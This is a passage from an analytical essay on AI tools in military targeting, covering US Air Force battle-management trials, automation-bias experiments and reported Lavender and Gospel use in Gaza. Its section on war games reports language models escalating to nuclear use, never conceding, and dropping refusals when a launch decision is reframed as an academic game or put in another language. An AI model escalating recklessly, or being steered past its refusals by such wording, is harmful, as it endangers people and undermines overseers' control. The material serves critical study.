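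An efficient schedule can reduce flexibility. A program that scores only planned strikes gives no value to an aircraft waiting on call, just as the assignment formula gives none to an unfired missile. Unless someone assigns spare aircraft a value or sets a minimum number, better scheduling could leave fewer of them available when the plan fails.

### Generating whole courses of action

A full course of action matches weapons to targets and sets out the supporting aircraft, routes, fuel and timing. In a two-week trial called MASH in 2026, the US Air Force tested software that assembles one. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes three linked functions. The first recommends actions forces could take against a target, the second ranks the weapons or other capabilities for each action, and the third adds the support each pairing needs.

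Each function works on the previous one's output. If "keep watching" is missing from the recommended actions, the software won't search for a drone to do it. The risk of losing the best option also grows with each function. If each of the three functions has a 90% chance of keeping that option, and their errors are independent, it has about a 73% chance of reaching the approver.

The first function involves the most judgement. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, says this function determines which actions are "possible, permissible, and desirable", from attack to rescue or resupply. Whether an action is possible depends on matters such as range and fuel, but judging whether it is permissible or desirable is much of what the approver is supposed to do. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, compares the software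 to a staff officer packaging options for a general.

MASH built on the DASH experiments of 2025, each of which tested one function. In every trial, software developers had about two weeks to build tools alongside serving battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

| Trial | Task | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommend actions | Teams with software decided seven times as fast | About as many as people made |
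| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Ten plans in about eight seconds; people took 16 minutes for three | About as many as people made, though some plans weren't viable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | Under one minute; people took about 19 | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |
| MASH, 2026 | All three together | One officer's team completed five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one | No rate published in the Air Force's account |

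The speed gains are probably too large to result from the test design alone, but their size is uncertain. In DASH 1, battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Because the software always came second, practice may explain part of the improvement. For DASH 2, Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold gain based on the time per plan, while Ohlund told DefenseScoop that recommendations came sixteen times as fast (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025).

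The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that overall accuracy in DASH 2 matched that of people, but one tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time. On average, three in every ten of its recommendations would be invalid. A single change to the tool's algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%, but an approver using it before that change would have had to find the invalid recommendations themselves.

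Ohlund also qualified the DASH 3 comparison in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers put participants under pressure and gave them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled ship, with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants forgot parts of a briefing of about 20 pages, while the company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing's spreadsheets and text for the software to read. A trained staff using familiar systems would therefore probably do better than 48%, and the tool might do worse than 97% with untidy wartime data. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

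The viability score measures how many of the listed plans would work, much like precision in target detection. The main question about narrowing is how often the software left out a plan that an experienced commander would have chosen, and none of these figures measures that, so even a perfect viability score would not answer it. Evaluators could measure it by asking experts to write their own plans first and then checking how many of those plans appear in the software's list.

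There is some evidence that the tools can widen a user's options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a space sensor might do the job without putting a crew at risk. The software suggested capabilities from other services that he had not trained to use. This is one operator's impression, but people do tend to propose the equipment they know, which limits their planning. It is also harder for him to tell when a suggestion is wrong if he doesn't know the equipment.

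The Air Force has since published less about performance. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* covers another DASH, held in July 2026, but gives no speed or error figures.

### Language models in war games

Some planning software includes large language models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that Anthropic's Claude is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System. They warn that such systems may recommend escalation because they prioritize a tactical gain without adequately accounting for its political consequences.

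War games offer some support for this worry. A 2024 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI described a simulation in which all five language models escalated in some form, in patterns that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), newer models played opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. Claude crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games but never started an all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through accidents built into the simulation. No model made even a symbolic concession when losing.

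Some accounts of these results are easy to misread. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, but Payne's paper says that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, which can stop short of use. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* (2026) bases its intentionally alarming title on the two accidents and one deliberate choice, to show how little such a headline can mean.

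Researchers also disagree about the cause. Payne hypothesises that training on human feedback encourages escalation, an idea War on the Rocks describes as reasonable. In this training, people's ratings of a model's answers steer its later behaviour. However, the most escalatory model in the 2024 simulation was the only one without such training, although a single model is weak evidence either way.

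The wording of a request can also change a model's behaviour. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game between two invented countries. Several refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. The researchers then kept everything before the final round the same and varied only the language of the prompt. The paper's full title suggests using Japanese to avoid a nuclear strike recommendation. However, only one country had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game outright, so a model that launched may have been following the incentives it was given.

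Wording can restrain escalation as well as encourage it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to an earlier war game and substantially reduced escalation. It concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The result shows that escalation isn't a fixed property of these models, but it also means that whoever writes a planning tool's standing instructions can influence how aggressive its options are, and the approver may never see those instructions.

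A broader objection is that these games are poor proxies for staff work. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that they test a decision no government is likely to hand to a machine. Payne agrees that governments are unlikely to do so. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). But he is concerned that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

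The objection is right about the headline percentages, because a model playing a national leader makes the final choice, whereas a planning assistant drafts options that people can discard. Claude's 86% is therefore not an estimate of how often it would propose a nuclear strike to a human staff, or of how often the staff would accept. The absence of concessions is more relevant, because a planning assistant with the same habit could leave withdrawal or negotiation off its list, and the approver would then choose only among ways to fight. A better test would give language models and experienced planners the same staff brief and compare how often their options include waiting, negotiating or pulling back.

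## Experiments on whether people accept machine recommendations

Legal and ethical writing on targeting software often assumes that human reviewers will rubber-stamp its recommendations. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that scholars have repeated this claim so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom, though few have evidence for it. A handful of researchers have now tested it on soldiers and cadets. Participants followed bad advice less often than the assumption implies, and some paid little attention to the software. But nearly all of these experiments gave people a single recommendation to accept or reject, so they reveal little about how people respond when the software leaves out options.

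### The aircraft test

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, created a test that later research on cadets reused. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail.

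Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. In each test round, they had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features hidden, and then gave an answer. In most rounds, an adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and the participant could keep or change their own. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right.

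People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding.

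Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, so this curve shows who follows an algorithm's advice, but not who follows it when they shouldn't. A separate result shows that, among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI were better at telling good advice from bad. Their accuracy in using it rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

The advice was right only about half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers, though participants had no way of knowing this. Real targeting software should be more accurate, which may make people less careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. An approver who has seen a system get hundreds of targets right may therefore be more likely to accept its next mistake than the survey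 participants were.

### Following wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

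| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer that the AI recommended | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often automation bias occurred, because they are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right and there was no bad advice to follow. The adjusted figures of 8.3% and 18.2% count only the rounds in which the AI was wrong. They also control for participants' age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, but almost all of the difference comes from excluding the rounds in which the AI was right. If half of the advice was wrong, the unadjusted rates for the remaining rounds are 7.8% (20 switches in about 258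 rounds) and 18.0% (143 in about 796).

Cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and civilians nearly one time in five. These rates may understate how often people who start with the right answer switch to a wrong one. The rounds seem to include people whose first answer was already wrong. The bad advice agreed with them, so they had no reason to switch, and the calculation behind these rates counts them as having resisted it.

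The civilians were also much worse at the task. They got 52% of the practice rounds right, while the cadets got 77%. Because the civilians did barely better than guessing, they had good reason to take advice. But the gap between the groups in taking advice remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it.

People can also accept a machine's mistakes because their organisation expects them to rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot air-defence missile that killed three people. Failures in the system's automated tracking and its equipment for recognising friendly aircraft contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their survey wouldn't detect this kind of problem. If a military's procedures place too much trust in an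 algorithm, even operators with no automation bias will pass on its errors.

### Rejecting or ignoring the machine

The numbers in the West Point study don't support Kahn and colleagues' strong conclusion of algorithm aversion. Cadets and civilians both appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of all rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But only about half of the rounds contained correct advice, so both groups would have had to reject it around 90% of the time, which is hard to believe. The figure more likely includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed.

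Kahn and colleagues say that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from people's confidence in their first answer. The study is therefore fairly good evidence of how often people follow wrong advice, but weak evidence of how often they refuse correct advice.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, compared software with human intelligence officers in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and asked participants whether to approve strikes. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. His essay does not give the size of the difference, which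 matters because a small difference would mean that few strikes are stopped.

The result shows that these soldiers didn't treat software as more authoritative than people, but not that they approved the right strikes. Suppose that only half of the strikes recommended on the basis of each source are justified, and that participants approve 80% of all recommendations based on human intelligence and 70% of all those based on software. This would count as aversion to the software, yet participants would have approved at least 20 unjustified strikes for every 100 the software recommended.

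Whether the reluctance was a mistake is also debatable. An officer may be acting sensibly by hesitating to kill many bystanders on the recommendation of a program they can't question. The researchers could call this aversion in the strict sense only if they knew that the software was right.

A survey is also calmer than a war, so a participant with one case to consider and no superior waiting for an answer can more easily be suspicious. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), a blog post that reproduces the paper's abstract, contrasted the finding with reports of very quick approvals in Gaza. The reader wondered whether people had behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them, which is possible.

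Cadets in an Australian experiment seem to have ignored labels like those that object-detection software produces. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each cadet played a gunner protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled weapon, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon in some clips and a phone or camera in others. The rules allowed the gunner to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels on the objects, and the researchers made some of these labels wrong.

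Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly. Correct labels apparently did not help, although they could have prevented many mistakes. In one set of clips, the published coefficients imply that cadets decided correctly about nine times in ten when the stranger had a rifle, but only about three times in ten when he had a camera.

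This partly answers Ekelhof's question about what happens when software labels an object a weapon before a person has judged it. In this experiment, people relied on what they saw rather than on the labels. But the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong, and they could see the object. An approver reading a summary of phone records has no such view of the target. The sample was also small enough that the experiment could have missed a real effect. In the second set of clips, the estimate for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with either no effect or a fairly large one.

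Rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as accepting it. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. An article from Georgia Tech (2026) lists the same shootdown while discussing automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. If Kahn and colleagues are right about what the system showed, the crew trusted it too little.

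In the Israeli experiment, distrust of the software made people less likely to strike, but on the Vincennes it led to a strike. The effect depended on what the machine was reporting. Someone who distrusts a target nomination may let an enemy escape, while doubting a report that an aircraft is civilian may lead to the deaths of everyone aboard. Training officers to be sceptical of software in general could therefore make some attacks less likely and others more likely, so a military would need to teach them which outputs to doubt.

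### Training, explanations and trust

The West Point result is an encouraging sign that training helps, but the study can't show that training caused it, because the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways. The cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the civilians. They all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and had taken the survey three years earlier. The cadets also knew more about AI, scoring 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, against 0.25 for the civilians. Of the 529 cadets whom the course director emailed, 45% volunteered and completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit.

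Cadets still did better after the statistical analysis controlled for several of these differences. Oddly, neither background in AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The West Point cadets might have done better because of their military training, the kind of person the academy admits, or how seriously they took the test. Randomly assigning some cadets to take a course on AI before the test and others afterwards would help separate these explanations.

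Cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether it was an algorithm or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and outside an experiment it usually would be. But the researchers had assigned the descriptions at random, so the "extensively tested" advisers were right no more often than the others. The cadets were relying on a claim they couldn't check, much as approvers do when they read that a system has passed its tests, which may have been run in a different country and season.

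In the Israeli study, giving participants more detailed information also eliminated the gap between how they responded to software and to human intelligence, according to Shereshevsky. A commenter on Schneier's blog who had read the paper said these scenarios included three points of source data. According to the abstract, such explanatory features reduced algorithm aversion and promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

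That may be true, but the gap would also have disappeared if the explanations had simply persuaded people to approve more of the software's recommendations, good and bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or hard to understand, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs in that review encouraged people to check the output independently. Showing three facts that the software selected because they support a nomination makes the nomination easier to believe. Adding a fact that counts against it would help people check it.

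The blog's commenter also reported that approval was higher among men, political conservatives and participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy. If so, the outcome can depend on who the approver is as well as on what the system shows them.

Senior officers express more caution about AI than would be expected if they were inclined to rubber-stamp its recommendations. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI system in a war against a powerful enemy. Nine features, such as the system's purpose, accuracy and regulation, varied randomly across the descriptions. Officers rated their trust in each system, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

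Civilian casualties had the largest effect on trust, reducing it by 0.31 at the highest level compared with the lowest. The highest level of precision increased trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest. Full autonomy reduced it by 0.09 compared with a system that left people some control, and international regulation increased it by about the same amount. The officers knew how many civilians each hypothetical system had killed, but somebody approving a real strike has only an estimate, which may come from the system itself.

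One officer wanted strike systems to be more than 95% accurate if no human was accountable. The hypothetical software in the section on ranked lists met that standard, yet more than half of the targets on its list were false.

It is also unclear how closely these ratings reflect behaviour, because no officer in Lushenko's survey accepted or rejected a recommendation. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko warned that officers may authorise systems they distrust. An officer who distrusts a system may still approve its output because a superior gave the order or because no other source is available.

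### Options that nobody shows

None of these experiments removed a good option to test whether participants would notice it was missing. In the aircraft test, participants always see both possible answers, friendly and enemy, so the software can't hide the right one even when it recommends the wrong one. In the Israeli study, participants decided whether to approve a proposed strike. The Australian cadets watched the whole scene themselves.

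The experiments also leave out half of the usual definition of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues explain that they could test only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether people missed something because the system raised no alert. Participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the chance that the software shows the approver the best option, *a* the chance that the approver chooses it if it is shown, and *g* the chance that the approver thinks of it and chooses it if it isn't. Then:

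chance of choosing the best option = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*g*

Suppose the software shows the best option 80% of the time. The approver chooses that option 90% of the time when it is shown and comes up with it independently 5% of the time when it isn't. The approver will then end up with the best option 73% of the time. If they always chose the best option when it was shown, this would rise to 81%. If they instead still chose it 90% of the time when it was shown, but came up with it half the time when it wasn't, the result would be slightly better, at 82%.

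The experiments on accepting advice help to estimate *a*, but they provide almost no information about *s*, which depends on the software, or about *g*. The image-search experiment described earlier provides slightly more, because it also recorded how often people failed to look at a target.

The best evidence on *g* comes from outside the military. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an AI agent makes choices on a user's behalf without mentioning the alternatives. In one example, a teacher asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a school trip. The teacher checks the agent's work against the aquarium's website and finds no mistake, but owes a surcharge on arrival because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The price was correct under that assumption, and nothing prompted the teacher to ask about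 residency.

In the experiment, 48 people considered questions that analysts could reasonably answer in several ways, with different results. Participants first gave their own estimate. They then saw either one analysis by an AI, which the researchers had chosen because its result was extreme, or several analyses, and estimated again. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the extreme result, using a standard measure called weight of advice:

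weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 40, sees an AI result of 80 and moves to 60 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means the person adopted it completely.

Participants who saw only one analysis relied on it too much. Those who saw several relied less on the extreme result and ended closer to the middle of the possible results. When asked what they would try next, participants rarely suggested a specific alternative and mostly kept the AI's choices. This suggests that *g* is low, at least when people are reviewing finished work that looks competent.

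Showing alternatives made the analyses harder for participants to take in. Going from three alternatives to nine brought little further benefit, and participants reported slightly more of the useful kind of mental effort with three than with nine. For a targeting screen, this would favour a few options that differ in kind, such as striking now, waiting and watching, over ten versions of the same airstrike.

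The study is small, and analysing data at a desk is very different from approving an attack. Officers learn to compare courses of action, so they may be better than these participants at noticing that one is missing, though they may be worse at it when tired or rushed. The alternatives in the study also came from a set of choices that experts had already checked. If a planning tool's options never include waiting, asking it for more plans may only produce more ways to attack.

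The order of events in the aircraft test also favoured the human, because participants had to commit to an answer before they received any advice. This made them look at the evidence and gave them a view of their own to defend. An approver usually starts from the machine's nomination. Militaries could copy the experiment by asking approvers to write down what they would do, and what they would want to know, before they open the software's list. This would take time, which a fast air-defence battle might not allow. But approvers would have a better chance of noticing a missing option, because they could compare the list with their own notes.

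A military version of the missing-option experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could give officers the same intelligence and a list of three plans, with the best plan randomly left off half of the lists. They would count how many officers who received those lists asked for another plan. Some officers should receive their lists from software and others from a human staff, since people may also fail to notice what a trusted colleague has left out.

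## Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed public accounts of soldiers approving targets nominated by software in war come from Gaza, where the Israeli military used several such programs after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Many of the details first appeared in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine. It draws on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets during the war. The Israeli military denies much of what they said.

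### What each program did

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposed buildings and other physical sites as targets. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald, describes it as software built on hundreds of predictive algorithms that searched satellite images, intercepted communications and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other military sites. One algorithm looked for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before Gospel, and that the machine generated 100 a day.

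According to +972's sources, Lavender gave almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracked people on the resulting list and alerted an officer when one of them seemed to have entered his family's home.

These alerts brought a target to an officer's attention when the target's family was likely to be there too, usually at night. The officer could still decline to strike. The program did not check for opportunities to strike the same man alone on a road or at a military post, so it would not have alerted anyone to them. An intelligence officer whom +972 Magazine calls A. said that the military bombed suspects at home "without hesitation, as a first option", because this was easier.

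### From a score to a strike

People made many of the decisions about a junior suspect before he was nominated, and those decisions applied to everyone like him. The table follows one nomination through the process that +972's sources described, except that the commander's approval in the last row comes from the military's account.

| Step | Decided in advance for a whole class | Decided for this person |
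|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The military may bomb any member of an armed wing at home, whatever his rank | |
| Score | Developers choose the training examples, and officers set the threshold | Software calculates his rating |
| Identity | Officers may rely on the list without examining the intelligence behind it | An officer checks that he is male |
| Tracking | | An officer adds him to Where's Daddy?, which later signals that he is home |
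| Weapon | Junior suspects get unguided bombs | An officer considers whether the building suits one |
| Civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for each junior suspect | An officer compares the estimate with the limit |
| Strike | | A commander approves, but officers don't always confirm that he is still inside |

Software had no part in the first of these decisions. In earlier wars, the sources said, the military bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after analysts had investigated each one. Extending this to every member created tens of thousands of potential targets. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked most of them, so the military used Lavender to list them.

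Developers then had to give the software examples of a "Hamas operative". A source who worked with Lavender's data science team said the examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. People who communicated in similar ways could receive high scores. An officer who saw only the score wouldn't know how broadly the developers had defined the term.

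Officers also changed the threshold according to the demand for targets. B., a senior officer, said that on days without enough targets they attacked at a lower rating, while superiors shouted for more. The lower threshold included police and civil defence workers. Another source said that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He later considered this a serious decision for someone at his level. A colleague who received an alert about one of those people might not have known that the person was being tracked because attacks had fallen.

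The choice of weapon also affected who was killed. Three sources said that the military used only unguided bombs against junior suspects, to save more expensive ones. If a suspect lived in a high-rise, it left him alone rather than use a precise bomb that could destroy a single floor. If he lived in a building with only a few floors, it could destroy the whole building. Putting a price on each missile changed the best plan in the weapon-assignment formula, and here the price of precise bombs meant that more of a suspect's neighbours and relatives died with him.

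The military replied in a statement printed in The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), that it chooses munitions on operational and humanitarian grounds and that a "clear majority" are precision-guided. According to CNN, American intelligence estimated in late 2023 that about 45% of the Israeli air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. Both statements could be roughly true, and neither includes a separate figure for strikes on junior suspects.

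### How many people, and how many errors

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants. B. described this as a peak and said that the number changed constantly with the threshold. The figure counts people the software flagged, and nobody has published a count of those the military bombed. The military denies that such a kill list exists.

The error rate of about 10% comes from a manual check. About two weeks into the war, the sources said, intelligence staff examined several hundred of Lavender's targets and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then approved sweeping use of the list. A 10% error rate across all 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly flagged, or roughly one in 600 of Gaza's other residents.

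The staff could compare the list only with other intelligence. This is a bigger problem than the sample size, since with 400 targets, chance alone would usually shift the result by no more than about three percentage points. The check also covered only the threshold in use at the time, although officers kept changing it.

It may also have missed errors about who was carrying a suspect's phone. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a suspect had given his phone to his son, his brother or some other man, whom the military then bombed. Checking whether the original suspect belonged to Hamas would not catch this. If the software was right about membership 90% of the time and, to invent a figure, right about who held the phone 90% of the time, it would be right about both only 81% of the time.

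### The dispute over 20-second reviews

B. also gave the best-known number, saying that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking that the person was a man, and did dozens of these checks a day. The military assumed that a woman on the list was a mistake, because the armed wings had no women in their ranks. Officers could check by listening to a voice, which could reveal that a suspect had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother.

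Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They cite only the Washington Post investigation, which drew on more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

The Post found that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. But it also reported that the military had relaxed its rules at the start of the war, requiring one piece of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction instead of two. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was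 male.

The Post's findings therefore contradict the idea that every review took seconds, but they support B.'s account of what officers sometimes checked. B. described one step, which came before an examination of civilian harm, so the claim that people had 20 seconds to decide whether to bomb a house goes beyond his account. Reviews probably varied a great deal between units and weeks, and neither investigation shows how common the shortest ones were.

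Kahn and colleagues make a stronger case when they stress the commanders' rules. Suppose the military bombs 100 homes, each containing one suspect and ten civilians, a ratio that A. used as an example. If everyone inside dies and ten of the suspects turn out to be civilians, the strikes have killed 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. Software that never misidentified anyone would have prevented ten of the strikes and 110 of the civilian deaths. A limit of five civilians per strike would have prevented all 100 strikes.

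### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describe a more careful process in a public statement last updated in October 2026. They say an intelligence analyst must independently examine anything that Gospel or Lavender suggests, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the resulting target. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm. The IDF also say they don't permit strikes by category and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack.

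In the April 2024 statement that The Guardian published, the military went further and said it did not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The tool in the lecture might not have been Lavender, but the military's denial covered any such system. In the updated statement, the military denies that the tools select targets autonomously but does not repeat the denial about prediction.

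Much of the military's account describes what its procedures require. That part could be accurate alongside the officers' descriptions of what people did, if officers ignored the procedures or met them with very brief checks. But the officers' accounts of junior suspects contradict the military's statement to +972 that "each target is examined individually".

Even a commander who followed every procedure may have approved or rejected a target without knowing that software had suggested it. A former senior military official told the Post that reports to senior leaders did not show whether intelligence came from an analyst or an algorithm. Analysts could click through to the data behind a prediction, but commanders weren't told whether a prediction was involved.

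### Limits on civilian deaths

The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage, a test known as proportionality. Jessica Dorsey, a scholar of international law at Utrecht University, argues that numerical cut-offs replace the judgement this test requires. A limit of 20 deaths sets the acceptable civilian harm in advance, regardless of what killing a particular suspect would achieve. One of +972's sources thought some junior suspects so unimportant that he called them "garbage targets".

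The limits on civilian deaths changed while the legal test of proportionality stayed the same. According to A., "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist." B. said that officers could at first kill up to 15 civilians for each junior suspect. After about a week the limit fell to five, which made attacks difficult because a whole family at home would exceed it, and then it rose again. A strike expected to kill a junior suspect and eight relatives would therefore have been allowed at first, then prohibited, and perhaps later allowed again.

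These limits have more support than the 20-second figure. One of +972's sources put the limit at 15 and another put it at 20. The Post cites a figure of about 15 from Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, and a figure of 20 from the New York Times. +972's sources also said the military had authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in each of several strikes on senior commanders. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, based on conversations with 15 intelligence officers, also reports authorised deaths in the triple digits.

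Armies set limits on expected civilian deaths before they had this software, and such limits can restrain them. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led campaign against Islamic State, said that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. Exceeding the American limit therefore forced a senior officer to think about the strike, whereas in the Israeli officers' account, nobody had to think about a strike that stayed below the limit. Dorsey's objection applies much more strongly to the Israeli practice.

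A limit also depends on an estimate of who is inside. One soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza with a simple formula:

occupancy = people now in the district / people who normally live there

The unit estimated how many people remained from phones connecting to a nearby cell tower. If occupancy was 25% or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and an estimated 2,000 remain, so occupancy is 20%. If the formula was as simple as the soldier described, every building there would get a green light, including one where 60 relatives had gathered for shelter. The commander would then be choosing among buildings that looked mostly empty because the software applied the district's occupancy to each of them.

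### More targets than before

Shereshevsky argues that the deeper risk is the number of lawful targets software can produce. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy forces but doesn't require them. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. In his illustration, a human process finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 a day, or about 180 times as many. An army could then cause far more destruction without breaking the law in any single attack. He and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem call what is lost the "principle of restraint".

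Even if every reviewer were careful and every score correct, an approver who judges one strike at a time may never be asked whether the thousandth is still worth carrying out. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) reports that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. That was more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014, and at least 2.9 times the daily rate.

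Shereshevsky says his argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies in such bitter wars would destroy much less without the software. Ben Daniel recounts a cabinet exchange, first published in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, that supports both answers. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000, the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. A shortage of targets was therefore slowing the bombing. But Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings, which suggests he might have wanted heavy bombing with or without a list.

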